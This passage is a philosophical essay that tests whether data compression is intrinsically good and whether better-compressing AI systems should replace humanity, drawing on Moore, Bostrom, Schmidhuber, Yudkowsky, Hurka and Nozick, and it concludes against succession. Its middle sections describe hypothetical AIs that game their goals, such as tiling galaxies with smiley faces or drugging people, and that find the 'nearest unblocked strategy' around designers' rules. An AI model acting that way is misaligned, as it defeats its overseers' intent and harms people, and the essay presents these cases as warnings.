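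Moore's argument leaves open whether compression is good in itself. He thought several things were, above all personal affection and the enjoyment of beauty, but he argued that none of them is good by definition. Someone who thinks compression is good in itself therefore has to argue for that claim rather than derive it from a definition.

Ethical naturalists, who think goodness is part of the natural world, reply that Moore's argument would also rule out scientific discoveries. In 1700, someone could sensibly have asked whether water was H2O. The question was open because "water" and "H2O" don't mean the same thing, yet chemists later discovered that they name the same substance. In the 1980s, philosophers such as Richard Boyd argued that goodness could turn out to be a natural property in a similar way. If so, an open question would show at most that two words have different meanings.

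This is a good reply to Moore, but it leaves the defender of compression with a lot to explain. Chemists accepted that water is H2O because it explained what water does, including why an electric current splits it into two volumes of hydrogen for every one of oxygen. A theory that goodness is compression would likewise have to explain why kindness is good and pain is bad. Pain already seems to be a problem for this theory. A steady toothache is easy to predict, so a record of it compresses very well, but that doesn't make the toothache any better.

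Terence Horgan and Mark Timmons raised a further doubt in the early 1990s. If people on another planet used the word "water" for a different chemical, they would mean something else by it, and their chemists would have nothing to argue about with ours. But suppose their use of "good" followed compression while ours followed well-being. If they proposed to replace a happy village with a very efficient compressor and called this good, we would think they were wrong, not that they meant something else by the word. This suggests that "good" doesn't pick out a natural property the way "water" picks out a chemical. Naturalists have answers to this, and the dispute is still open, but none of their answers makes "good" more likely to refer to compression than to well-being.

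### The orthogonality thesis

If Nick Bostrom's orthogonality thesis is right, intelligence does not guarantee that a being will know what is good and act on it. This would weaken another possible argument for succession, that very intelligent beings would do both. Bostrom set out the thesis in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), where he described intelligence and final goals as "orthogonal axes along which possible agents can freely vary". Final goals are those an agent pursues for their own sake.

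In *General Purpose Intelligence*, Armstrong says the orthogonality thesis is false if taken literally. An agent that wants to be much less intelligent won't stay intelligent for long, and one whose goal takes twenty years to check can't function at all. Leaving out such cases, he defends the narrower claim that highly intelligent agents can exist with almost any final goal. He uses "intelligence" to mean effectiveness at achieving goals.

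Armstrong's first argument is that AIXI, Hutter's ideal agent, works with whatever reward signal it receives. AIXI can't exist, so he imagines an agent with similarly unlimited resources and some goal G, which designs a smaller agent to pursue G in the real world. Anyone who thinks that no intelligent real-world agent could have goal G must say that this designer would fail, and that a human society would also fail even if it had a million years, enormous resources and a strong motive, such as a believable threat of destruction. Armstrong finds this very hard to accept.

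For AI at about the human level, he points to the range of human motives, from those of saints and firefighters to those of serial killers. If any person has ever had a goal, people should be able to build an AI with a similar one, if necessary by copying that person's brain in software. He admits that these arguments don't prove the thesis for every AI they could build, but thinks they make it more likely.

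If intelligence is compression, the thesis is even easier to defend, because the gardener and the wrecker from the earlier example have the same compressor but pursue opposite goals.

Some critics argue that reason limits which goals an agent can have. Armstrong cites András Kornai, who builds on the philosopher Alan Gewirth's *Reason and Morality* (1978). Gewirth argued that anyone who acts for a purpose must regard their own freedom and well-being as necessary, and so must claim a right to them. Since they can base this claim only on being an agent, they must grant the same right to every other agent. The weak point is the step from needing something to having a right to it. A burglar needs the householder to stay asleep, but doesn't have to believe that the householder owes him this. Other critics think that any AI that starts with a few mild constraints tends toward certain moral systems,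 but that could be true of many AIs without being true of all possible ones.

Forethought makes a case for handing many decisions to AIs, which it expects to decide much better than people on a range of important subjects. It favours AIs that would revise their values after careful philosophical thought, and argues that locking in something close to current human values would probably lose almost all the value the future could have. This is compatible with the orthogonality thesis. If highly intelligent agents can have almost any goal, their builders have to make sure they care about moral reflection. An AI that reflects well and one that never questions its goals might be equally good at predicting text.

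The orthogonality thesis is about which goals an intelligent agent can have, and it implies nothing about what is good. It is compatible with intelligence being intrinsically good, since a torturer's intelligence could be valuable in itself even if his goal was terrible. It is also compatible with there being moral truths, because an agent might know them and not care. Armstrong notes that Bostrom didn't base the thesis on Hume's theory of motivation, and Armstrong sets aside the dispute over moral truth.

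Refuting the thesis would not establish line 2 either. If every sufficiently intelligent agent had to be kind, that would be an excellent reason to want intelligent agents, but we would want them for their kindness, and their intelligence would be valuable because it led to that kindness.

The thesis does rule out inferring an agent's goals from its intelligence, so someone who wants better compressors to take over can't assume that they will use the future well.

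### From better to successor

Even if compression is intrinsically good, line 4 assumes that having more of an intrinsic good entitles a being to take the place of one with less. People don't usually accept this among themselves. A neighbour who would enjoy your house more than you do has no claim to it, even if enjoyment is intrinsically good. Some accounts of moral standing would give a vastly happier machine extra weight in moral decisions, but that extra weight doesn't give it the right to replace others.

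Replacing humanity with more valuable AIs wouldn't always make the world better. Suppose humanity is worth 10 units and its AI successors would be worth 100. A world with both is worth 110, so replacing humanity would make it worse. Replacement is better only if the two compete for resources and the AIs could produce more than 10 additional units with humanity's share. If they could produce 30, a world of AIs alone would be worth 130. But to conclude that AIs should replace us, one must also hold that we ought to produce the largest total value, no matter who loses. That moral theory is controversial and doesn't follow from the claim that compression is good.

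Sutton expects succession and welcomes it, but he said on the Dwarkesh Podcast that change should be "voluntary rather than imposed on people". Under that condition, AIs couldn't replace humanity just because they were better compressors, since people could refuse.

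## What maximising compression would favour

Someone who thinks compression is good in itself still has to specify a *maximand*, the quantity to be made as large as possible. It could be short descriptions, bits saved, skilful compressors, or compressors that keep improving, and these options favour very different worlds.

| Maximand | How to score a world | What scores highest |
|---|---|---|
| Short description | The fewer bits it takes to describe the world, the better | A blank world |
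| Bits saved | The length of the raw data minus their compressed length | Endless repetition |
| Skill of compressors | How few bits the world's compressors need for some agreed test data | Excellent compressors, whatever they do |
| Compression progress | The bits observers save by improving their own compressors | Data that look random at first and turn out to be simple |

### Blankness, repetition and skill

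If short descriptions are good in themselves, the best data has almost no content. The winning program in the Hutter Prize compresses a gigabyte of Wikipedia to 111 MB, while a gigabyte of zeros can be described in a few dozen bytes. Replacing the text with zeros would shorten the description by nearly 111 MB, about 19 times as much as the prize's winners saved between 2019 and 2024.

Using an ideal compressor changes the result but doesn't improve it. In Hutter's thought experiment, a program of a few kilobytes might generate the whole history of the universe. The description of a blank universe would then be at most a few kilobytes shorter, so a flourishing planet and a dead one would be almost equally good by this measure.

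If we count bits saved, emptiness scores zero because there is nothing to compress. The easiest way to score highly is to repeat something. A terabyte of zeros takes hardly more space to describe than a gigabyte of them, so compressing the terabyte saves nearly eight trillion bits, over 1,100 times as many as the prize record saves on Wikipedia. The content of the repeated part hardly matters. A million copies of a recorded symphony save about as many bits as a million copies of an equally long recording of someone screaming.

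The skill of compressors is closer to what the argument for succession needs, since its conclusion is about better compressors. But a compressor is just as skilful when it's switched off, so a warehouse of idle machines would score as well as one in which the same machines were all working. The score also doesn't depend on how the skill is used, so the gardener who used forecasts to keep plants alive would score the same as the wrecker who used the same forecasts to kill them.

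It also isn't clear how to add up skill across minds. If only the best compressor counts, every other mind is unnecessary once that one exists. If every compressor counts, a billion copies of the best one are worth a billion times as much, although the copies know nothing that the original doesn't.

### Compression progress

Jürgen Schmidhuber's measure, *compression progress*, handles blankness and repetition much better. It is the number of bits an observer saves on its data by improving its own compressor. In *Driven by Compression Progress*, Schmidhuber (2008) gives the example of Newton's law of gravity, which makes falling apples more predictable, so a record of their movements takes fewer bits. Einstein's general theory of relativity made further progress by explaining cases where Newton's predictions were slightly wrong.

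In the formal version, an agent stores its whole history h, which contains everything it has observed and done. At time t, it has a compressor p(t), and C(p, h) is the number of bits that a compressor p needs for the history h. The agent's reward for progress at the next step is

r(t+1) = C(p(t), h(≤t+1)) − C(p(t+1), h(≤t+1)).

Here h(≤t+1) is the history up to and including step t+1. Both compressors encode the same history, so the reward depends on how much the compressor has improved, not on how much data has arrived. An agent that cared only about progress would choose the actions that maximise the expected total of these rewards over its lifetime.

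For example, suppose a robot records its surroundings in stretches of 1,000 bits and then tries to improve its compressor.

| What the robot observes | Bits before learning | Bits after learning | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A dark room | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| White noise | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0 |
| A tune with an unfamiliar pattern | 900 | 300 | 600 |
| The same tune, once it knows the pattern | 300 | 300 | 0 |

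The dark room is boring because the robot already knows all there is to know about it, and white noise is boring because there's nothing to learn. Schmidhuber thinks people choose music in much the same way, avoiding both a song they have just heard ten times in a row and one so strange that they can't make out any pattern in it.

Schmidhuber distinguishes between beauty and interest. Data are beautiful to an observer who needs few bits to encode them, and interesting while that number is falling. The 2008 paper has a sign error that makes beauty increase with the number of bits. *Formal Theory of Creativity & Fun & Intrinsic Motivation (1990-2010)* corrects it.

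In 1990, Schmidhuber rewarded his first curious agents for prediction errors, assuming that errors would lead to learning. But white noise always produces errors, so such an agent could keep watching television static forever. Herrmann and Schmidhuber (2026), in *Position*, call this the "Noisy TV" problem. Schmidhuber's 1991 solution was to reward improvements in prediction instead. Herrmann and Schmidhuber point out that an agent has to choose what to study before it knows how much it will learn. They therefore define interestingness as a forecast of future progress, based on past progress.

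The agent is rewarded when its compressor improves and can encode earlier data in fewer bits, and the reward is the number of bits saved. Its total reward over a lifetime is therefore the number of bits the compressor needed for the data when they arrived minus the number it needs at the end. This total is largest for data that seem complicated at first and turn out to be simple.

This is a problem for the argument for succession. A beginner who needs 900 bits to encode the tune and learns to do it in 300 makes 600 bits of progress, while an expert who needed only 300 from the start makes none. If progress were the measure of a good world, a steady supply of beginners could be better than a stable population of experts. Better machines might still make more progress than people by discovering regularities that people never would, but being a better compressor wouldn't be an advantage in itself.

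### Did Schmidhuber propose a moral goal?

Schmidhuber presented the theory on 3 October 2009 at the Singularity Summit in New York, a conference on the future of AI. He offered compression progress as the principle behind curiosity, creativity, art, science, music and humour. The New Atlantis (2009) covered the talk live. Schmidhuber described a robot that finds a dark room boring, and argued that artists and scientists both try to capture the essence of things in a shorter form. He said one caricaturist could draw Barack Obama's face in five lines. The reporter objected that people who admire a Jackson Pollock painting admire the painting itself, not any simple equations that might be behind it.

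Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI safety researcher who was in the audience, remembers Schmidhuber making a bolder proposal. In MIRI's *AI Alignment*, the transcript of a 2016 talk, Yudkowsky says sarcastically that Schmidhuber had found "the one true utility function" to program into AI. *unforeseen maximum*, an entry on the Alignment Forum, gives a similar account, in which Schmidhuber proposed compression gains as the "best and most moral utility function" for an AI. The argument for compression as an intrinsic good has so far lacked a defender, but Schmidhuber would be one if these accounts are accurate.

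Schmidhuber's published work doesn't support this. In the 2008 paper, he writes that the real goal of many cognitive systems is to solve problems from outside, not just to satisfy their curiosity. He recommends building in curiosity because it helps an agent learn when rewards for solving those problems are rare. This gives compression progress instrumental value. He does call the bits saved an "intrinsic reward", but he means a reward the agent generates for itself, unlike food or praise, and such a reward need not be good in itself.

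He comes closest to a claim about value in the appendix, where he assumes that compressing the history "is good and should be done". In the same sentence he sets aside the possibility that curiosity might be harmful and "kill the cat", so this looks like a simplifying assumption in the design of an agent rather than a moral principle.

Yudkowsky may be remembering something Schmidhuber said aloud, but The New Atlantis mentions no moral claim. In 2026, Herrmann and Schmidhuber were still presenting compression progress as a guide to learning. The evidence favours reading the idea as a theory of what drives curious agents. Someone else could still adopt it as a moral goal, and Yudkowsky's objection would apply to them too.

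### The key to a gigabyte of zeros

After the talk, Yudkowsky suggested that an agent could score higher on Schmidhuber's measure by building a certain device than by doing science. The device would encrypt a very regular stream of ones and zeros, show the agent the result, and then reveal the key.

Mahoney's example of encrypted zeros lets us quantify this. One version is a file of a billion zero bytes encrypted with the standard cipher AES-256, using the key "foobar". Suppose the device uses this file.

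1. The device shows the agent the encrypted gigabyte. The agent can't find a pattern, so it needs about 8 billion bits to store the file.
2. The device reveals the key, which is six characters long, or 48 bits.
3. The agent replaces the file with a program that encrypts a billion zeros using that key. Even if the program takes up 10 kilobytes, the agent saves more than 7.99 billion bits.

By comparison, improving from gzip's 323 MB on the Wikipedia file to the Hutter Prize record of 110.8 MB would save an observer about 1.7 billion bits. Learning the word "foobar" would therefore count as nearly five times as much progress.

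The device can then choose a new key and start again. A fast computer might guess a key of six lowercase letters, because only about 309 million exist, but it couldn't guess a random key of 256 bits. Knowing how the device works wouldn't make it boring, because each new file would look random until its key appeared. Schmidhuber's agent looks for data that it can't compress now but expects to compress later, and the device produces such data regularly.

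It would also quickly outdo people. Schmidhuber estimates that a human life rarely lasts much more than 3 billion seconds, and that the brain could store sensory input at about 100,000 bits per second. That comes to 300 trillion bits, and nobody can save more bits by compression than they have stored. A device that encrypted and revealed a gigabyte per second would exceed this limit in less than eleven hours.

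Yudkowsky uses the example as a warning about designing AI. People choose a goal because the good outcomes they can think of score highly, but they miss an outcome that scores higher and isn't good. In another of his examples, programmers tell an AI to produce smiles, expecting it to make people happy, and it fills the galaxies within reach with molecular smiley faces. *Unforeseen maximum* suggests that Schmidhuber overlooked the encryption device because it was strange and appealed to him less than art and science.

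The example doesn't require a powerful AI, or even a real device, to be an objection to a theory of value. If compression progress is good in itself, revealing the key to a gigabyte of encrypted zeros does a lot of good, yet it seems to do none.

### Rayhawk's random seed

Looks (2010), in *Compression Progress, Pseudorandomness, & Hyperbolic Discounting*, discusses a similar objection by Steve Rayhawk. Suppose a pseudorandom generator stretches a seed of n bits into 2n bits, and an agent has to store them all because it can't find the pattern. If the agent is then given the seed, it can store the seed and the short generator program instead, which takes about n bits. The agent has made about n bits of progress, and a longer seed would allow as much progress as anyone wanted. As Looks says, most people would find this very uninteresting.

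Looks points out that the objection depends on how the agent counts computing time. If computing time doesn't count, the agent doesn't need the seed. It can store about the first n bits of the sequence, together with a short program that tries every possible seed until one reproduces them and then prints the rest. This also takes about n bits, so learning the seed saves almost no bits. But an agent with unlimited time wouldn't need most scientific discoveries either, because it could search directly for the shortest description of its data.

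Looks also considers a rule like Levin's, which adds the logarithm of the running time to the length of the program. He estimates that learning the seed would then save only about log n bits, but this seems too low, apparently because it leaves out the part of the sequence that the search program has to store. Suppose n is 1,000. The program has to store about 1,000 bits of the sequence, and trying every seed takes roughly 1,000 × 2^1,000 steps, which adds 1,010 bits. The total of 2,010 bits is no better than storing the sequence as it is, so learning the seed still saves about 1,000 bits.

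In any case, he accepts that Schmidhuber's theory is meant for agents that don't have time to try every seed, and the objection holds for them.

### Can a better rule exclude the device?

A good reply to the simplest version of Yudkowsky's example is that an agent that chose the key itself would gain nothing from the device, because it could compress the encrypted file from the start. But in the version in *unforeseen maximum*, the device generates the key internally, so even the agent that built it has to wait to learn the key.

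A defender might call this cheating, since the agent has arranged its own ignorance. But people do the same when they ask a friend to set them a puzzle, and the puzzle can still be worth solving. Perhaps the difference is that a puzzle takes effort, whereas the device just reveals the answer. But the device could reveal all but 40 bits of the key, leaving the agent to try about a trillion possibilities. Requiring effort would also exclude much ordinary learning, since most people learn Newton's law from a teacher.

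Another possibility is to count only learning that helps with new data. This would exclude a key that works for only one file but include Newton's law, which also applies to apples that haven't fallen yet. But if the device kept using the same key for a year after revealing it, the key would help the agent predict a huge amount of new data, even though all of that data would be encrypted zeros.

Limiting the data to nature would exclude the device, but also paintings, music, jokes and much of mathematics, which Schmidhuber particularly wanted to explain. Allowing data made by other agents would bring these back, but two agents could then build devices for each other.

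Rewarding compression can encourage pointless behaviour even when the data are natural. An agent that films a million falling apples before working out the law of gravity saves about a thousand times as many bits as one that films a thousand, although both learn the same law. An agent rewarded for the bits it saves therefore does better to delay working out the law and keep filming.

Yudkowsky expects this to happen whenever designers add rules to a bad goal, and calls it the *nearest unblocked strategy*. For example, an AI whose goal is to make people smile might try to give them heroin. If its designers forbid this, it might alter people's brains to produce opiates, which has much the same effect without breaking the rule.

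The restriction to nature reflects a plausible idea, that it's better to understand the world than an arbitrary device. But that is a judgement about what is worth knowing, and it doesn't follow from counting bits, which favoured the device.

### Compression as one value among several

A more modest defender could say that compression progress is one good among others, such as pleasure and friendship. In the simplest version, Schmidhuber's agents already add the reward for compression progress to any external reward. On the modest view, nobody would have to build encryption devices if that meant giving up things that mattered more.

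Simply adding the values together doesn't achieve this. Suppose one bit of progress is worth only a billionth of a happy day. A device that produces 8 billion bits per second then does as much good each second as eight happy days, and as much in a year as about 690,000 years of happy life. The defender could value each bit even less, but a larger device would make up the difference. A limit on how much compression progress can contribute would solve the problem, but someone would have to set that limit by deciding how much progress is worth compared with everything else.

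With such a limit, the proposal is believable. Many people think curiosity and discovery are part of a good life, but not all of it. But this version gives little support to succession, because a machine that compresses better than people might lack the other goods, and its advantage in compression could count only up to the limit.

### Does every maximand fail?

Compression may not deserve the blame for what happens at the extreme, since almost any single quantity leads to something strange if an agent pushes it far enough. *Unforeseen maximum* argues that what people value is too complex for a simple formula to capture, just as the text of *Hamlet* is too complex for a 1,000-byte program to reproduce. One suggestion in the entry is *mild optimisation*, which means building AI that doesn't try so hard to get the highest possible score.

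This is a fair point about designing AI. Smiles are usually a good sign, despite the galaxy of molecular smiley faces. Likewise, the encryption device is no reason for scientists to stop looking for short theories.

Someone who objects to filling the galaxy with pleasure can still agree that one pleasant afternoon is good. This defence is weaker for the claim that compression progress is good in itself, because most people who see no value in a billion encryption devices would see none in the first one either, even if it ran only once and nobody gave up anything for it.

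### Weighting the data

Looks proposes to weight compression progress by the kind of data, so that progress on the knowledge in books or pictures of human faces would count but progress on pseudorandom sequences would not. He admits that this *weighted compression progress* is less elegant than Schmidhuber's principle, but thinks it may be more practical.

Of these repairs, this one deals with the device most directly. It also makes the outside judgement explicit, because someone has to decide which data matter before counting bits. Looks thinks that people's interests depend on their lives as embodied, social beings, and that even music and mathematics are worth compressing only because of their connection to such lives. A successor with a different kind of life might need different weights, and a better compressor wouldn't necessarily be better at choosing them.

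Under the proposal, even with the weights, paying attention to important things is good because people learn to describe them more briefly. Looks himself doubts that people simply want as much of this as possible. They tend to overvalue immediate rewards, so they risk rushing through an experience and getting less out of it. He suggests that they therefore prefer art that makes them slow down, even if something else would have offered more progress in total.

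A long friendship is a harder case. A friend's face has a high weight in Looks's scheme, but after forty years there is little left to learn about it. This is not a problem for a theory of curiosity, since Schmidhuber allows that something can remain beautiful after it stops being interesting. But if the theory is treated as an account of value, it implies that the forty-first year of the friendship would be worth almost nothing and that it would be better to exchange the friend for a stranger.

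## Understanding and unity as the goods behind compression

Weighted compression progress depends on a judgement about what is worth knowing, and some philosophers start from such a judgement. They value order among many different things, or a mind's understanding of that order. Both are close to compression, because order in the data makes a shorter description possible. These two goods provide the best case for thinking that something like compression is good in itself.

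Two cases help compare these views. In the first, a scientist drops a ball from 1,000 evenly spaced heights and times each fall to 20 bits of precision, so the list of times takes 20,000 bits. She discovers the law of falling bodies and uses it to explain the times. The law takes about 200 bits to state, and correcting its predictions for small measurement errors takes 5 bits per fall, for a total of 5,200 bits. In the second, an archive file of the same length contains the same law and corrections, but it lies in a sealed vault where nobody will ever read it and no computer will ever run it. The scientist and the archive use the same regularity, unlike Kepler and the stenographer, who saved the same number of bits by using different ones.

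### Simple laws and a rich world

In *Discourse on Metaphysics* (1686), Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz argued that God chose to create the most perfect world, the one "simplest in hypotheses and the richest in phenomena". Hypotheses here are roughly laws of nature, and phenomena are what happens under them.

A law alone does not make a world good, because every possible world has one. Leibniz claimed that however someone marks points on paper, there is a formula for a line that passes through all of them in order, and that the outline of any face has a formula too. But he added that when a rule is extremely complex, whatever follows it passes for random. Chaitin treats this passage as a forerunner of his own theory, in which a string is random if no program much shorter than the string can print it.

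Leibniz therefore counts a short description as part of what makes a world good. A blank world has the simplest laws imaginable, but it lacks richness. Leibniz compared God to a good architect, who would not choose a design only because it was easy to build. He doesn't say how much richness is worth giving up for simpler laws, and richness is hard to define. The encryption device follows a short rule and its output looks different every time, yet few people would call that output rich.

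This standard ranks whole worlds, and the scientist and the archive could exist in the same one. The archive at most expresses the world, but Leibniz writes later in the *Discourse* that a single mind is worth a whole world because it also knows the world.

### Unity among different things

Robert Nozick thought that people value many things for their *organic unity*, the degree to which they join diverse parts into one order. Philosophical Disquisitions' *The Moral Problem and Nozick's Theory of Value* (2021) reconstructs his argument from *Philosophical Explanations* (1981), which starts from how people rank things. They prefer paintings that unify varied colours and themes to monotonous ones. They rate a theory more highly when it explains more diverse data, as Newton's does compared with Kepler's. They value human beings, whose bodies coordinate billions of specialised cells, above worms.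 Nozick allowed that other things, such as pleasure, could also be good.

Hegel and F. H. Bradley had held similar views. Hurka (2014) explains in *Value Theory* that, on such a view, a whole is better the more its parts differ and the more tightly they fit together. This standard is clearly better than counting bits saved, since it gives little value to a million copies of one symphony, which lack diversity, or to white noise, which lacks unity.

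On Nozick's theory, a short description is only a sign of the good. Falling balls and orbiting planets obey one law of gravity, and a record of their movements compresses well because of that unity. But the compressed file doesn't have the same unity. A compressor removes every regularity it can find, so what remains looks like a series of coin tosses. Of the archive's 5,200 bits, 5,000 record only measurement errors. Nozick made a similar point about a gramophone record, whose grooves correspond exactly to the sounds of a performance but don't have the organic unity of the music.

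Philosophical Disquisitions finds Nozick's case sketchy, since he never defines organic unity precisely and offers little evidence that people's rankings follow it. Even if they do, unity may not be what makes the highly ranked things good. *Complexity based moral values*, a forum post, proposes that many moral judgements rest on an intuitive idea of complexity. A commenter on the post replies that true beliefs are always consistent, but making beliefs consistent doesn't make them true. Similarly, the things people value may all be complex, or unified, without being valuable for that reason.

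### Knowledge that explains other knowledge

Thomas Hurka is a perfectionist, meaning he thinks that knowledge and achievement make a life better in themselves. When he interviewed for a job at Harvard, someone asked him whether it was intrinsically good to know the number of grains of sand on Coney Island beach. Hurka (2024) admits that he didn't have a very good answer. He now says that even trivial knowledge has a little value, and he explains why other knowledge has far more.

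One reason is extent. The laws of motion cover every object at every time, while a fact about the grass in one lawn covers only that lawn. Hurka thinks there must be an upper limit to this kind of value, because otherwise knowing one scientific law would be worth incredibly more than knowing a particular fact. The number of other truths a person has used the knowledge to explain may matter more. Biologists who study a single pond have a narrow subject, but they may be able to explain a great deal about it.

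Hurka illustrates this with a deliberately simple count. Each truth someone knows is worth one unit, plus one more for every other truth they have used it to explain.

- Seven unconnected truths are worth 7.
- If one truth explains the other six, it is worth 7 and the others 1 each, for a total of 13.
- If one truth explains two others, and each of those explains two more, the total is 17. The truth at the top is worth 7 because it helps explain all six, the two in the middle are worth 3 each, and the four at the bottom are worth 1 each.

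The shortest descriptions of the last two cases can be the same length. If the explanations let someone work out the other truths, they could store only the top one in either case and recover the rest. But on Hurka's count, someone who knew only the top truth and had never used it to explain anything would have just 1 unit. The shortest description would be worth the least, and the structure with two levels of explanation would be worth the most, even though a good compressor would leave out most of it as redundant. Hurka values the explaining, and short descriptions are a by-product of it.

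Hurka's theory also removes the advantage of filming a million falling apples before working out the law of gravity. He would sort truths into kinds and give little extra value to another truth of the same kind. Newton's explanation of both falling bodies and planets is then worth more than an explanation of a thousand further falls. Hurka accepts that this sorting requires judgements about value.

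The scientist has the kind of knowledge Hurka values. Her belief in the law is true, her evidence justifies it, and she has used it to explain the times. The archive has no beliefs, so it has no such knowledge. If good evidence had led her to a false law instead, Hurka might give her belief about half the value, even though a false law can shorten a record just as much as a true one.

### Understanding as a kind of compression

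Daniel Wilkenfeld's *Understanding as Compression* (2019) argues that to understand something is to have a compact mental representation of it and the ability to generate useful information from that representation. He remembers a fellow student who memorised an entire logical proof for an exam and would have been lost if he had forgotten one step. An experienced logician remembers the general strategy and a few rules, and can rebuild the proof from them.

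On this account, compression is part of what understanding is. But the representation also has to be accurate, it has to produce information useful in the context, and a person has to be able to work with it. Wilkenfeld says that a pattern in a proof's symbols might be a fine way for a computer to encode the proof, but remembering the pattern would not usually help a person understand the proof. He also discusses systems of logic that use a single connective, the Sheffer stroke, which are more economical than ordinary systems but harder to understand. *Compressing Graphs* (2023) develops the idea by modeling what someone understands as a graph, a network of connected items, that they can compress.

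Wilkenfeld gives instrumental reasons why understanding matters, and doesn't claim that compression is intrinsically good. He says that compact representations save memory. Few people could remember the first 50 Fibonacci numbers, but anyone who knows the rule can work them out. He adds that compact representations help people avoid overfitting, so that they make better predictions.

To show that an intrinsic good lies behind compression, one has to add a premise like Hurka's, that understanding is good in itself. The idea is old. Grimm's *The Value of Understanding* (2011) reports that several scholars think the Greek word *episteme*, usually translated as "knowledge", meant something closer to understanding, the good of grasping how the parts of the world fit together. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Value* says more cautiously that people value such cognitive successes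 at least for their practical benefits and perhaps also for their own sake.

Together, Hurka's premise and Wilkenfeld's account make the strongest argument for valuing something close to compression. The argument supports valuing only compression that amounts to understanding, and the archive's does not. Bowery might disagree, since he thinks a system that comprehended all the knowledge in Wikipedia should be able to generate true statements consistent with it. The archive might generate correct predictions if someone ran it, but nobody ever does in the vault, and the potential to be used this way is not itself understanding.

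### Does anyone have to be conscious?

The archive lacks both consciousness and any process that uses the law. To separate the two, suppose an AI system without consciousness has the same law, applies it to new falls and detects when a measurement doesn't fit.

This system is much harder to dismiss. In *Understanding as representation manipulability*, Wilkenfeld (2013) calls understanding a mental phenomenon, and in the later paper he calls it a cognitive state of persons. But he doesn't list consciousness among his conditions. For Hurka, the answer depends on whether an unconscious system can have justified beliefs. Under John Stuart Mill's theory of higher pleasures, any understanding the system had would have little or no value. As Hurka interprets the theory, reading poetry has little value unless the reader enjoys it, and the same would apply to understanding a law.

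Other philosophers deny that value requires a mind. Hurka points out that a good world without minds is not self-contradictory, so those who think value requires consciousness have to argue for it. He describes the last human being, who can either set off a bomb that destroys all life forever or leave the plants and animals to continue. Many people think setting off the bomb would be wrong. Hurka also asks whether people should start life on Mars if they could do so without giving anything up, and some environmental philosophers would say yes. The dissertation *Intrinsic Value, Organic Unity and Environmental Philosophy* bases the value of non-human nature on its degree of organic unity.

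The bomb is a weaker example than it seems, because animals can suffer and enjoy things, which is a reason to spare them. If only plants remained, fewer people might object to the bomb. Those who still did would have little reason to care about the archive, because a forest has many different parts that support one another, while the archive is mostly random corrections. An unconscious AI civilisation with many different, cooperating parts would have a better claim to value than the archive. So denying that value needs a conscious subject could help the case for AI successors, but it wouldn't make compression good in itself.

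### From understanding to replacement

Even if understanding is intrinsically good and AI systems will have much more of it than people, the conclusion that AI systems should replace humanity requires at least four further premises.

1. The value of understanding adds up impartially, whoever has it.
2. Understanding in an AI system counts as much as the same understanding in a person.
3. The additional understanding outweighs the claims of existing people and every other good that would disappear with humanity.
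4. Humans and AI systems cannot both flourish.

Jeremy Bentham and Mill added up value impartially across people, and some perfectionists do too. Joseph Moore (2024), who summarised Hurka's lectures for an Oxford ethics blog, reports that Hurka wants governments to consider the whole population's total knowledge and achievement. Many modest instances could then outweigh a few great ones. But Hurka defends only non-coercive measures, such as subsidies, so even someone who adds up understanding need not accept forced replacement.

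Simple addition also implies that an enormous population whose members understand almost nothing could be better than a smaller population of brilliant minds, which many people reject. Averaging avoids this, but Hurka notes that some versions of it imply it would be best to kill people who are below average. Friedrich Nietzsche thought a society's value depended mainly on its few most excellent members. If those members were AIs, his view might favour them over humanity without adding anything up, though it would make most of the AIs as unimportant as most people.

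Others reject this impartiality. Many people think a father should care more about his own child's pain than about a stranger's, and a theory can allow for this by giving the child's pain more weight from the father's point of view. Human understanding might likewise have more weight from a human point of view.

Experiential successionists can give AI understanding the same weight as human understanding, since they already see moral worth in a universe of AI systems alone. Those who require consciousness will reject equal weight unless AI systems turn out to be conscious. Hurka's test of generality doesn't refer to any species, which favours equal weight for any AI that has knowledge. Wilkenfeld's account is less favourable, because it ties understanding to how people process information. An AI whose representations no human mind could use might compress far better than people do and still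 understand nothing in his sense.

Even with equal weight, we still have to decide how to count copies. Hurka gives low value to further truths of the same kind. If that also applied across minds, identical copies of an AI would add little value beyond the first. If every instance counted in full, as Moore's summary suggests, replacement could look good simply because AIs are easy to copy.

Someone who ranks understanding far above all other goods could accept the premise that it outweighs everything else. But Hurka doubts that even a tiny amount of one good outweighs every amount of another, and he also counts happiness, virtue and loving relationships as goods. Nozick didn't regard unity as the only value either. Hedonists reject the premise because they think only pleasure is intrinsically good. They might still favour replacing people with AIs if the AIs would be happier, but for a different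 reason.

Replacement might be wrong even if it led to a better world. Consequentialists think people should always do whatever has the best outcome, but many other philosophers think it is wrong to kill one innocent person even to save five. According to Hurka, some explain this by a duty not to destroy what is valuable, which is separate from the duty to promote it and stronger. Leibniz's argument doesn't answer this objection. Daily Philosophy's *A Philosophy Written in the Mountains* explains that he thought a perfect being could not act less perfectly than it was able to. But Leibniz's God chooses among possible worlds before creating anyone, so nobody yet has a claim to stay alive.

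AI systems could replace humans without killing anyone if people stopped having children, but this could still harm the last generations. In *Death and the Afterlife*, Samuel Scheffler suggests that if people learned that humanity would die out in 30 years, they would see no point in living. Hurka finds this wildly exaggerated and says he would carry on playing golf and doing philosophy. But he agrees that it is valuable to take part in something that earlier generations began and later ones will continue. A defender of succession could reply that AIs would continue human philosophy and science. This is a fair reply about work such as physics, but it is less convincing to someone who hoped for grandchildren.

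The premise that there is **no room for both** is mainly a factual claim. Sutton's prediction that the most intelligent beings will gain resources and power gives it some support, but people could lose power without dying out. Anyone who expects enough resources for both can reject the premise without deciding what is good.

Leibniz and Nozick also give us a reason to want both to survive. Two very different kinds of mind make a richer world than one, and the world would also be more unified if they explained their discoveries to each other. Hurka mentions the view that a world is better when it contains a broad diversity of species, even if no species is better than another. In *On the Intrinsic Value of Diversity*, Baum and Owe (2024) examine whether diversity of any kind is good in itself. If it is, AI successors would have to replace everything that people already understand and produce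 enough extra understanding to make up for the loss of human ways of thinking and living.
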